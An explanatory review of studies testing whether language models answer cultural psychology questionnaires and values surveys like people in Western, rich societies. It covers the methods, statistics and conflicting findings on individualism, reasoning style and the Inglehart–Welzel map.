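# Do large language models reproduce a single cultural psychology profile?

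## What is a cultural psychology profile, and how is one taken from a language model?

Cultural psychology is the study of how thinking, motivation and behaviour differ between human societies. Researchers give the same questionnaires and small experiments to people in many countries and compare the results. A population's cultural profile is its pattern of scores across several of these measures, such as how far its members put their own goals ahead of the group's, how they sort objects, and how strictly they expect one another to follow social rules. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, replies to text with text, so a researcher can give it a questionnaire too, score the replies and look for the human population with the most similar pattern. The usual hypothesis is that this population will be what psychologists call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised,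 rich and democratic).

### The WEIRD critique

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) introduced the acronym WEIRD in *The Weirdest People in the World?* to criticise fellow behavioural scientists for publishing claims about humans in general after testing only a narrow group. They cited a count of papers in leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries with 12% of the world's population, including 68% from the United States. In the main journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

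The more contentious part of the argument is that WEIRD people are unusual. If people everywhere responded alike, a narrow sample would do little harm. Henrich and colleagues compared industrialised with small-scale societies, then Western with other industrialised societies, then Americans with other Westerners, and finally university-educated Americans with other Americans. On visual illusions, economic games, moral reasoning and ideas of the self, the WEIRD group was repeatedly near one end of the range, with Americans often at the very end. Other findings were similar across societies. For instance, the same five broad dimensions of personality emerged in most of the 51 countries where researchers had tested students.

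Henrich and colleagues left surveys of personal values out of that review because nobody had assumed that values were universal. Much of the research on language models uses such surveys, and there "WEIRD" means that a model's answers resemble those of people in rich Western countries, which is a different finding from an outlying result in an experiment. Henrich and colleagues also warned readers not to treat their comparisons as a single continuum from less WEIRD to more.

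Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, accepted the point about recruitment but doubted some of the differences. They suggested that people in different places may play an economic game differently because they interpret the situation differently, not because of any deep psychological difference. Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs (2023), in *Psychology's WEIRD Problems*, took the critique further. The American share of samples in leading journals had fallen only to 62% by 2014–2018, and they argued that better sampling would not be enough, because psychology's theories, methods and institutions are WEIRD as well. The typical experiment is set up like a school test, in which a researcher sets problems and a participant dutifully solves them.

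### Three groups of measures

Individualism gives priority to personal goals and autonomy, while collectivism gives priority to the goals and obligations of one's group. Psychologists mostly use these terms for whole societies. For individuals, they use the term self-construal, which goes back to *Culture and the Self* (Markus and Kitayama, 1991). Markus and Kitayama argue that American culture encourages people to discover and express what makes them distinctive (an independent self), whereas many Asian cultures stress attending to others and fitting in (an interdependent self).

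Singelis turned this idea into a questionnaire in 1994. The original had 24 items, and SPARQtools' *Self-Construal Scale* is a later version with 30. Half of the items concern independence, such as "I enjoy being unique and different from others in many respects". The other half concern interdependence, such as "It is important for me to maintain harmony within my group". Respondents rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researcher averages each half separately, giving two scores, because a person can hold both views of the self at once. A respondent who agrees with everything therefore scores as both highly independent and highly interdependent.

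An older test has people write twenty answers to the question "Who am I?" instead of using rating scales. Ma and Schoeneman (1997), in *Individualism Versus Collectivism*, counted how many of these answers named a social category, such as a role or a group. The share was 12% among American college students, 80% among Maasai and 84% among Samburu, two Kenyan pastoralist peoples. It was 58% among Kenyans employed in Nairobi, but only 17% among Kenyan university students in the same city. Schooling and city life seem to matter here at least as much as nationality, and an average for Kenya would hide these differences.

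Styles of reasoning are distinct from views of the self, although the two tend to go together. Analytic reasoning means considering an object apart from its surroundings, focusing on its attributes, and applying categories and formal rules. Holistic reasoning means focusing on the context and the relationships within it. The most common test is the triad task, in which people choose which two of three things belong together, such as a monkey, a panda and a banana. Someone who pairs the monkey with the panda has used a category (both are animals), while someone who pairs it with the banana has used a relationship (monkeys eat bananas).

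Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004), in *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, gave ten such triads, mixed with ten fillers, to 43 European American and 250 Chinese students. They scored each person by subtracting the number of categorical pairings from the number of relational ones. The European Americans clearly preferred categories. None of the Chinese groups did, and most clearly preferred relationships. The word list offered 14 relational pairings and 11 categorical ones, which could push everyone's score in the relational direction but cannot easily explain a gap between groups who saw the same list.

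This contrast extends beyond East Asia and the West. Henrich and colleagues cite Russian students who also grouped objects by practical function, and farmers in Chile and Tanzania whose sorting was even more holistic than the Chinese pattern. Much also depends on which sorting task a researcher picks. *Thinking and Intelligence*, an open textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges, describes a 2002 experiment as finding no cultural difference in categorisation as such, only in whether people judged similarity by the whole image or by its parts. This is compatible with the description by Henrich and colleagues, who cite the same experiment as evidence for a difference because the Americans sorted by a fixed rule and the East Asians by overall resemblance.

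Tightness is the degree to which a society has many strong norms and tolerates little deviance. Societies low in tightness are called loose. In *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*, Gelfand, Raver and colleagues (2011) asked 6,823 people in 33 nations to rate their agreement with six statements from 1 to 6, including "People in this country almost always comply with social norms". Pakistan scored highest at 12.3, followed by Malaysia at 11.8 and India at 11.0. The United States scored 5.1, and Ukraine, the loosest, scored 1.6. The samples were not nationally representative, and about half of the respondents were students, but students and working adults ranked the nations similarly (their scores correlate at .83).

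Looseness overlaps only partly with being WEIRD. Norway (9.5) scored as tighter than China (7.9), and Brazil and Estonia scored as looser than the United States. Across nations, tightness and individualism had a correlation of −.47, so each accounts for a little over a fifth of the variation in the other. Tightness had no relationship with national wealth. Differences between nations explained only 13% of the variation in people's answers about how strict their country is, and the rest was among people living in the same country.

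The tightness statements differ from the other two groups of measures because a person rating them describes "this country". This makes them awkward to use with a language model, which does not live in a country.

### How a model could acquire a culture

Developers build a language model in two stages. During pre-training, a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model can continue any passage but is not yet a useful assistant. During post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on judgements about which of several answers is better, many of them from paid human raters. Atari, Xue and colleagues argue in *Which Humans?* that both stages could make a model reflect a particular culture. People outside WEIRD societies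 are less likely to be literate, to use the internet or to write text that AI companies can easily collect, and the data contain far more English than any other language. Raters also decide what counts as harmful or offensive, and societies disagree about that.

The training technique might also affect a model's profile, regardless of who wrote the training text. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Cultural Psychology of Large Language Models* that a model uses the whole context to predict the next word, which sounds holistic, and that its output follows regularities learned in training, which sounds analytic. Because this reasoning is compatible with either result, models have to be tested to find out which style they show.

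### Giving a test to a model

In a simple example, Jin and colleagues gave four existing measures to two OpenAI models of the time, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The measures included the Self-Construal Scale, a triad task and the Analysis-Holism Scale, a 24-item questionnaire on attention, causes, change and contradiction.

The researcher writes a prompt containing an instruction, the answer scale and one or more items. For the Self-Construal Scale, the instruction is essentially to rate agreement with a statement from 1 to 7. The prompt must not name a country, culture or persona if the researcher wants the model's default profile. Researchers sometimes have to change a test's wording slightly. Atari and colleagues rephrased the triad task so that the model would return usable answers, and they ran it 1,100 times because early trials had produced some invalid ones.

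A setting called temperature controls how random the output is. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the program draws one. At temperature 1 it uses those probabilities unchanged. At any other temperature T above 0, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Low temperatures favour the most likely words, high temperatures make the probabilities more even, and at 0 the program always takes the most likely word.

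Temperature affects the average of a model's answers as well as their spread. Suppose a model gives the answer 6 a probability of 60%, the answer 5 a probability of 30% and the answer 4 the remaining 10%. Over many runs, the average is 6 at temperature 0, 5.5 at temperature 1 and about 5.4 at temperature 1.5, so a score is incomplete without its temperature. Jin and colleagues ran their tests at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, but they give the temperature of their baseline as 1 in the results and 0 in the methods.

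The researcher then repeats the test. Jin and colleagues ran ten repetitions in each of 14 conditions, which varied the model, the temperature and the wording of the prompt. Ideally, each repetition starts in a fresh session, because earlier answers in the same conversation become part of the model's input, and a series of 6s makes another 6 more likely. Jin and colleagues do not specify in their methods whether they used fresh sessions. After the last repetition, the researcher reverses the scores for reverse-worded items (on a scale of 1 to 7, a 2 becomes a 6) and averages the scores.

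A model's average score has no cultural meaning until it is compared with human scores, and there are two common ways to compare them. One is to compare levels. Jin and colleagues compared each model's average with published norms, from 702 people for the Analysis-Holism Scale and 382 for the Self-Construal Scale, and tested whether the difference was statistically significant. This shows whether a model scores above or below one particular sample, but not which country it most resembles. Significance is also easy to reach here, because ten runs of one model vary far less than ten people do.

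The other way is to look at the pattern of answers across many questions. Atari and colleagues used the World Values Survey, a repeated survey of values and attitudes with national samples from dozens of countries. They drew 1,000 answers per question from a GPT model, roughly the size of a national sample, and correlated its averages with those of each nation. This correlation captures which statements get more agreement than others but ignores a uniform shift, so a model that answered every question one point higher than the Dutch average would still correlate perfectly with the Dutch. The 1,000 answers also differ from a sample of 1,000 people because their spread reflects the model's temperature setting rather than differences in people's lives.

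Human norms can also include adjustments that are easy to miss. Gelfand and colleagues expressed each answer relative to that person's average across the survey, to correct for people who agree with everything, and then multiplied the national scores by ten. The American score of 5.1 is therefore not on the 1-to-6 answer scale and can't be compared directly with a model's raw average. Comparing models with people also assumes that a scale built for people measures something comparable in a model, which researchers dispute.

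### Four questions in one

The statement "Language models have a WEIRD psychology" contains at least four claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

1. Is the default profile closest to WEIRD populations? Closest need not mean close. Some population will always be the nearest, even to a model whose answers resemble nobody's.

2. Do the different measures agree? Among people they agree only loosely, as Norway's tightness shows. A model might describe itself as independent and still sort monkeys with bananas, and then no single population would be a good description of it.

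3. Do different models agree? Developers in different countries use different text and different raters, and they replace their models every few months. Jin and colleagues list their reliance on ChatGPT alone among the limitations of their study.

4. Does the profile hold when the prompt language changes? Prompt language is the language in which the researcher puts the test. A country cue, such as an instruction to answer as a person from Japan, is something else, and an experiment that changes both at once cannot separate their effects. It also matters how much moves. If a model prompted in Chinese gives different answers to a handful of items, in no consistent direction, its answers have changed but its profile has not. A change of profile would require shifts on several measures towards the scores of Chinese respondents, or at least towards those of some other identifiable population.

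## Whose survey answers do models resemble when no culture is named?

The claim that language models answer like people in WEIRD societies comes mainly from the survey part of *Which Humans?*, which Atari and colleagues released in 2023. Their human data came from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. Between mid-2017 and early 2022, its interviewers questioned representative samples of adults, mostly face to face at home, on topics such as religion, family, trust, politics, migration and security. After cleaning the data, Atari and colleagues compared the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations with the GPT model's 1,000 answers per question, on 262 variables.

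They first treated the model as one more nation and ran a cluster analysis, which repeatedly joins the most similar members of a set into groups. The model's closest companions were the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group containing Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away. (They also gave the model a triad task and a self-description task, and report WEIRD-like results on both.)

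### A correlation of correlations

The best-known number in the paper, r = −.70, comes from a two-step analysis. Atari and colleagues first correlated the model's average answers with each nation's, which gave each nation a resemblance score. They then correlated those scores with the nations' cultural distance from the United States, using an existing index that covers 49 of them. Resemblance falls as distance grows, and distance accounts for about half of the variation in resemblance (.70 squared is .49). The result hardly changed when they used ranks instead of raw values (−.72), and it held in a check that allowed for neighbouring nations being alike.

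There are two reasons not to read too much into −.70. First, the index of cultural distance is built from World Values Survey answers, so a model that resembles Americans on this survey will almost automatically resemble other nations less the more their answers differ from American ones. Second, the number measures how regularly resemblance declines with cultural distance, not how high it is. Resemblance scores that fall from .9 to .7 across the 49 nations could produce the same −.70 as scores that fall from .3 to .1.

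The correlations with development avoid the circularity because the development figures come from outside the survey. The model's resemblance to a nation correlated at .85 with the United Nations' Human Development Index, .85 with the logarithm of income per person, and .69 with the share of people who use the internet. On these figures, a nation's wealth predicts the model's resemblance to it better than its cultural distance from the United States does, although the two measures may not have been tested on the same set of nations.

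### Nearest without being near

Atari and colleagues describe the model as an outlier among human populations, but closest to WEIRD ones. An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose a survey has two questions, each with answers from 1 to 10.

| | Question A | Question B | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 7 | 10 | – |
| United States | 7 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Germany | 8 | 4 | 6.1 |
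| Ethiopia | 4 | 4 | 6.7 |

The distance is the straight line between two points, so the model is √(1² + 6²) = 6.1 from Germany. Its nearest neighbour is the United States, at a distance of 5, but the two most different nations, Germany and Ethiopia, are only 4 apart. The model is therefore further from every nation than any two of the nations are from each other. A chart of question A alone wouldn't show this, because it would put the model at the same point as the United States.

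Atari and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real data when they ran a principal components analysis, which looks for the combinations of questions on which answers vary most. The model was again near the WEIRD nations on the first two components, which cover 34.3% of the variation, but it was an outlier on the third and fourth. Many later studies place models on a two-dimensional map, which can miss this kind of difference.

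### Models on the cultural map

Researchers usually use the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which summarises a country's values with ten survey questions. They cover happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and the qualities people want in children. The answers place each country on two axes. One runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values.

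Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) used this map to test OpenAI's models in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. The 2024 published version covers five models, from GPT-3 (released in 2020) to GPT-4o (May 2024). The prompt told the model that it was "an average human being" answering a survey question. For every model except GPT-3, they averaged the results over ten variants of that wording. They then measured the straight-line distance on the map between each model and each of 107 countries and territories.

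GPT-4o was closest to Finland (a distance of 0.20) and Andorra (0.21) and farthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). GPT-4-turbo was closest to the Netherlands, GPT-3.5-turbo to Sweden and GPT-4 to Australia. All five models leaned towards self-expression. They varied more on the secular-traditional axis, where GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the global average. Tao and colleagues saw no trend over time.

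The prompt's phrase "average human being" makes the result odder, because most people do not live in WEIRD societies and a model that took the phrase literally would have landed near the middle of the map. The match with Finland probably did not come from anything specifically Finnish, since GPT-4o's distance from the real Finnish position grew from 0.20 to 2.43 when the prompt described the respondent as born and living in Finland. For most countries, naming the country did bring GPT-4o's answers closer to the real ones. Its average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

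The similarity among OpenAI's models might have come from that company's training. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeated the procedure on five models that anyone can download: Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 from Meta, Gemma 3 from Google, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS. It used the same ten questions and straight-line distance, and generic prompts that named no country. The five models fell close together on the self-expression side. Their average distance from the world's countries ranged from 2.22 for Llama 3.3 to 3.15 for the larger GPT-OSS, similar to the 2.39 to 3.35 that Tao and colleagues found. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be specific to OpenAI, but all five models come from American companies.

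In a second paper, *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) gave the same five models 234 jobs in their prompts, such as accountant or nurse. The answers for most fields of work stayed on the self-expression side, many of them close to Protestant Europe. Within that region, the answers were more secular for auditors and cybersecurity analysts and more traditional for religious occupations. Naming a job in the prompt moves the answers, but not nearly far enough to cover the range of human societies.

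### Western, or just rich?

"WEIRD" combines five properties that tend to occur together, and two studies from 2025 tried to separate them. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values Prevail?*, tested GPT-3.5 Instruct on 47 World Values Survey questions about social values, attitudes and stereotypes, with human data from 64 countries and territories. They chose this old model because GPT-4 refused to answer more often and tended to put nearly all its probability on one option. The default prompt asked how an average person in a certain country would answer, without naming the country.

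Qi and colleagues read off the probability that the model assigned to each option rather than sampling answers. They compared these probabilities with the percentages of people choosing each option, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average number of steps that answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if half of a country's answers must move up one step on a four-point scale to match the model's, the distance is 0.5, or 0.17 after dividing by the maximum possible distance of 3. Unlike a correlation between averages, this measure picks up differences in how much people disagree with one another.

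The model's answers were closer to those of countries that scored higher on each of the five WEIRD properties. When Qi and colleagues put all five into one regression, only national income (a standardised coefficient of −0.47) and being Western (−0.32, only just significant at p = .047) remained significant. They also grouped countries by how well the model reproduced their answers when the prompt named the country. The model matched two groups well. One contained the United States and other English-speaking countries, along with parts of Western Europe and Latin America, and the other contained Russia and major East Asian societies. The close match with East Asia is a problem for studies that use the region to represent the non-WEIRD world, though it shows how well the model imitates a named country, not whose answers it resembles by default.

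Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, compared five models' answers with those in the 2017–2022 wave of the World Values Survey, which they count as 279 items in 13 blocks. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, the Chinese model Qwen, and BLOOM, whose training text spans 46 natural languages. For each question, the researchers sampled as many model answers as each country had respondents. They compared the answer distributions using Jensen–Shannon similarity, which works option by option and ignores the order of the options. They then ranked the countries by similarity to each model and compared these rankings with the countries' ranking on each WEIRD property, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

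All the rankings correlated positively but modestly with WEIRDness. For democracy, tau ranged from .42 for GPT-3.5 to .30 for BLOOM and Qwen. (Ignoring ties, .42 means that the two rankings put 71% of country pairs in the same order.) For being Western, it ranged from .28 for GPT-3.5 to .14 for Qwen and .11 for BLOOM. For income, it was between .15 and .18 for every model, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that wealth does not clearly separate the countries that models resemble from the rest.

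This is nearly the opposite of what Qi and colleagues found. The two teams used different questions and different distance measures, and only Qi and colleagues held the other four properties constant. Rich countries also tend to be democratic and to have long schooling, so with about 65 countries it is hard to attribute the effect to any one property. The .85 correlation with income in *Which Humans?* supports wealth as the explanation, but it has the same problem. The studies agree that the models' answers better match the WEIRD end of the range as a whole.

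Zhou and colleagues attribute BLOOM's lower WEIRDness to its multilingual training. They also plot each model's distance from a country against the country's overall WEIRD score, with both on a scale from 0 to 1, and get a slope of −0.66 for BLOOM and −0.91 for GPT-3.5. Noise could also explain the difference. A model that answers more erratically resembles every country less consistently, which weakens the relationship between its distance from a country and that country's WEIRD score, even if its training data are no more diverse.

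Their paper also argues that less WEIRD models more often give answers that violate human rights, such as agreeing that "a man who cannot father children is not a real man". Using three models as judges, they counted violations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 15.6% of BLOOM's answers and 11.9% of GPT-4's. The models with rates between these two fit the argument less well. GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD model, had 13.9% and Qwen had 14.0%, while Llama-3, which was more WEIRD than Qwen on all five properties, had 14.7%.

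### Newer models, from the second half of 2026

Three studies from August and September 2026 tested newer models, several of which already have successors. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the map test on twelve models and compared them with 88 countries. The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, several small Chinese models and AceGPT, which targets Arabic speakers. Two models, including AceGPT, refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten were all in the self-expression half, whichever country they came from.

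In other respects, the ten models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a moderate self-expression score of 1.28, compared with 3.66 for GPT-4o and 6.05 for GPT-4o-mini. Two of the Qwen models had secular scores above the top of the chart. One of these, with 3 billion parameters, was almost five units from the 7-billion-parameter version, twice the largest shift that Nguyen and Ahmad produced by changing the prompt's tone. A gap that large within one Chinese model family is hard to attribute to the developer's culture. *AI Bias* also reports meaningful differences between GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama on World Values Survey items.

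Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash with the ten questions behind the map. They asked the models how "a population of adults" would divide among the options, rather than for their own answers, and averaged ten such estimates. They also constructed the map's axes differently from Tao and colleagues, so the two studies' distances are on different scales.

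With no country in the prompt, the models' estimates were 0.49 to 0.62 units away from the real position of a country, averaged over 40 countries. The average country is only 0.40 from the centre of the map. A model that had simply estimated the world average would therefore have been closer to the typical country than any of these four. Daryani and colleagues also list the countries whose positions, as each model estimates them when the prompt names the country, are nearest to that model's no-country estimate:

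| Model | Nearest countries and territories, closest first |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Uruguay, United States, Argentina, Taiwan, Chile |
| GPT-5.5 | Argentina, Uruguay, United States, Singapore, Chile |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Taiwan, Singapore, United States, Uruguay, Argentina |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Argentina, Uruguay, Taiwan, Chile, Thailand |

Germany, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were all in the sample, but none is on any of the lists. Uruguay is on all four, and it was also next to the GPT model in *Which Humans?*. Each distance is between two estimates by the same model, so the order could change if real survey answers were used instead. Still, the adults that these models describe by default don't look particularly north-western European. Newer models may differ from older ones, or estimating a population's answers may give a different result from answering the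 survey directly. The study changed both the models and the task, so it can't separate these explanations.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, came closest to a bare questionnaire, giving models only the question and its scale, with no system prompt or persona. They used the European Social Survey of 2023–2024, which had 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel, rather than the World Values Survey, whose questions and results models have probably seen in training. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek 47 questions, 20 times each, and counted each model's most frequent reply to a question as its answer.

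The alignment score for a person and a question is 1 − d/n, where d is the gap between the person's answer and the model's, and n is the number of answer options. If a person answers 2 and the model 4 on a five-point scale, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. On the questions that all the models answered, the average score ran from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. These averages are hard to interpret, because a model that always picks the middle of the scale is never far from anyone's answer. Comparisons between groups are more useful. Wightman and colleagues found that the models were better aligned with Europeans who were richer, more educated and from more Western countries, so "Western" is too coarse a label for the people these models resemble, even within Europe. A person's country alone explained about as much of the variation in alignment as 15 social characteristics together,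 and the two combined explained considerably more.

### Is there any group that models resemble?

Some researchers doubt that models' answers resemble those of any one population. In *Machine Bias*, Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2024) gave models survey questionnaires and found that the answers to every question were strongly biased, covering only a small part of the range of human opinion. But the bias varied randomly from one question to the next. To invent an example, a model might answer a question about abortion like a young Dane and a question about national pride like an elderly Jordanian. Boelaert and colleagues call this machine bias, in contrast to social bias, in which a model consistently favours the same groups.

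One way to separate the two views is to split the questions into batches and rank the nations by their similarity to the model in each. The rankings should be roughly the same if the model leans towards one group, and should differ if the lean is random. Atari and colleagues did something like this by repeating their analysis on six sets of questions, including happiness, trust, economic values and political attitudes. The patterns were similar across the sets, and the model was especially close to WEIRD populations on politics. This is evidence for a social bias, at least for that model.

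The models' consistent lean towards self-expression also suggests a social bias. All five models that Tao and colleagues tested leaned this way, as did all five that Eren and colleagues tested and all ten that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map. Random biases would have scattered the models over both halves of it. The models are not independent, since their developers train them on much of the same text, but shared text is one way a social bias could arise.

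Some evidence for social bias is weaker than it appears. Zhou and colleagues give examples in which GPT-3.5 answered like New Zealanders, Germans, Canadians or the Dutch, but they took these from the 20% of questions on which models were closest to WEIRD countries. One example is a question about how often the police or military interfere with private life in the respondent's neighbourhood. GPT-3.5 chose "not at all", as did 77% of Singaporeans. A model has no neighbourhood, so it is hard to see what shared value these matching answers could reflect.

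Other findings suit machine bias better. The GPT model in *Which Humans?* was an outlier on two of the main dimensions of human variation, and the Qwen models' positions on the secular axis look more like accidents of training than like any culture. The answers also vary too little. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77% of the questions that Wightman and colleagues asked, whereas people within a single country disagree about most such things. (DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%.)

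Some models may have no opinions to compare. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that 43 models' answers to an American census survey depended heavily on how the options were ordered and labelled. When the order was randomised, the answers became nearly random. A model like that will seem to resemble whichever group has the most evenly spread answers, whatever that group believes. This may apply to some of the older and smaller models above, but it poorly describes Claude Opus 4.6, which repeats its answers so often.

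The evidence best fits a mixture in which many models lean towards the answers of rich, liberal societies but also answer some individual questions unlike any nation. How much each tendency contributes is unknown. To estimate this, a researcher could find a model's nearest nations on half of the questions and check whether they are still the nearest on the other half. The researcher could also compare the model's distance from its nearest nation with the usual distance between nations with similar answers. Both checks need answers to many separate questions, but the cultural map reduces ten answers to two numbers before comparing them.

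## Do models answer as individualists?

The surveys behind the cultural map cover many topics, so a model's lean towards self-expression doesn't necessarily mean it ranks personal goals above the group's. Psychologists have separate tests for individualism, and researchers have given several of them to models. One researcher has also looked for individualism in the advice models give.

### Describing an average person

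*Which Humans?* includes a version of the "Who am I?" test. Atari and colleagues asked a GPT model 1,100 times to "List 10 specific ways that an average person may choose to identify themselves", starting with "I am…". The replies leaned towards personal characteristics rather than roles and family ties, as replies from people in WEIRD societies do.

The human participants had described themselves, however, while the model described somebody else. (The Self-Construal Scale, which Jin and colleagues used, at least has respondents rate first-person statements.) Atari and colleagues present the result as the model's picture of an average human being, and that picture is inaccurate, since most people are not WEIRD. But the result doesn't show whether the model would describe itself as independent. The wording may also have contributed to the result, because it implies that people choose their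 identity. One of Atari and colleagues' examples of a personal characteristic is "I am a football player", which another researcher might have classed as a role or group membership.

### The horizontal and vertical scale

*Unveiling Cultural Cognition in AI* (Tang, Zeng and Dong, 2025) used a 32-item questionnaire that splits individualism and collectivism by attitude to rank. Horizontal individualists want to be unique and self-reliant, while vertical individualists want to win ("Competition is the law of nature"). Horizontal collectivists value harmony among equals, and vertical collectivists stress duty and obedience within the group. Respondents rate each item from 1 to 5, and someone who gives every item a neutral 3 scores 60 out of 100 on each of the four parts.

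Tang and colleagues ran the questionnaire ten times on each of eleven models and analysed the run closest to each model's average. Eight of the eleven scored higher on individualism than on collectivism. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 75 for individualism and 66 for collectivism. The exceptions were GPT-4o mini (67.5 and 85), the Chinese model Moonshot-v1 and the small open model Vicuna-7b. All eleven scored higher on the horizontal individualism items, which are about being oneself, than on the vertical ones, which are about beating others.

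It is hard to say how individualist these scores are, because Tang and colleagues compared them with the neutral midpoint and not with people. In their role-playing experiment, nine of the eleven models scored higher on collectivism than on individualism when told to answer as Americans (GPT-4o scored 73.5 on collectivism and 68.5 on individualism). Interpreted the same way, these scores would make the simulated Americans collectivists. Both people and models may agree more readily with statements about harmony than with statements about competition.

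### Hofstede's individualism score

The best-known individualism scores for countries come from Geert Hofstede, who derived them from surveys of IBM employees around 1970. The current version of the questionnaire, the Values Survey Module 2013, has 24 questions and gives scores on six dimensions. The four individualism questions ask how important certain features of an ideal job are, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance). The formula is

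IDV = 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) + C

where each m is a country's average answer to one question:

- m01: having enough time for personal or home life
- m04: having security of employment
- m06: doing interesting work
- m09: having a job that family and friends respect

Low numbers mean high importance, so the score rises when people care more about personal time than about security, and more about interesting work than about respect. Suppose a country's averages are 1.8 for personal time, 2.0 for security, 1.7 for interesting work and 2.9 for respect. The two differences are 0.2 and 1.2, and 35 × 0.2 + 35 × 1.2 = 49. The constant C shifts all countries' scores equally, to bring them roughly between 0 and 100. If C is 11.5, this country scores 60.5.

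The formula does not work for a single person. One person's answers are whole numbers, so the score can only move in steps of 35, about half the distance between Hofstede's scores for the United States (91) and China (20). The dimension also describes how country averages differ, and answers that correlate across countries need not correlate across individuals. Someone who wants everything from a job will rate both security and interesting work as important, even if countries with high average ratings for one tend to have low ratings for the other. Komisarof and Akaliyski, in *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (2025), quote Hofstede's own warning that "Cultures are not king-size individuals". They also advise against equating this dimension with scales for individuals, such as the one for horizontal and vertical individualism and collectivism.

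Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, nevertheless treated models as if they were countries. They tested six models in English and in Chinese, each time with no country cue, an American cue or a Chinese cue, and collected 20 completed questionnaires from every model under each of these six conditions. In a second paper from December 2025, *The American Ghost in the Machine*, they tested eight models without a cue and with cues for six countries, and collected 50 questionnaires from every model under each of these seven conditions. The default prompt told the model that it was "an average person answering a survey question", and they used a very high temperature to get varied answers. These are the individualism scores for English prompts without a country cue:

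| Model | Developer's country | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | 104.25 | 103.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 95.5 | 80.45 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 85 | 78.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | United States | 78 | 76.95 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 60.5 | – |
| GPT-4 | United States | 51.75 | 45.45 |
| Llama 3.1 | United States | – | 41.95 |
| Claude Opus 4 | United States | – | 25.85 |
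| Mistral Large | France | – | 6.95 |

The two Chinese models are at the top, and the American model Claude Opus 4 is within six points of Hofstede's individualism score for China. The papers' headline results obscure this because they add up a model's distances from a country on all six dimensions. By that measure, Claude Opus 4 is closer to the United States (a total distance of 114) than to China (161).

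Some of these scores look like those of one respondent rather than a population. Mistral Large scored 6.95, exactly the value of C in the second paper, so its two differences cancel out. That would happen if it rated all four job features the same, so the score could reflect a lack of preference rather than the extreme collectivism it suggests in the table. Llama 3.1 scored 41.95, exactly 35 points higher. When Luther and Brown added cues for six countries, Llama 3.1's score was always either 6.95 or 41.95.

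The constant is also a problem because Luther and Brown chose it to put the highest and lowest scores in each study equally far from 50. It was 11.5 in the first paper and 6.95 in the second, so identical answers would score 4.55 points lower in the second. A model's distance from the real United States therefore depends partly on which other models and cues are in the study, although the order of the models does not.

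Hofstede objected to this kind of comparison in *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (2013). Scores are comparable only between matched samples, whose members are alike in everything except nationality. A new sample will usually reproduce the differences between countries but not the published scores. No human sample matches a language model in this way.

Later research casts doubt on the differences too. In *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) asked the four individualism questions of people, mostly students, in 57 countries. The resulting country scores correlated with the published ones at only .23. If one sample had scored higher than the other by the same amount in every country, the correlation would not have dropped. They also calculated Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when answers to the questions in a scale rise and fall together.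 Researchers usually want at least .70, and here it was .04. The four questions evidently don't measure a single thing across countries, so DeepSeek's high score shows little beyond how it ranks features of a job.

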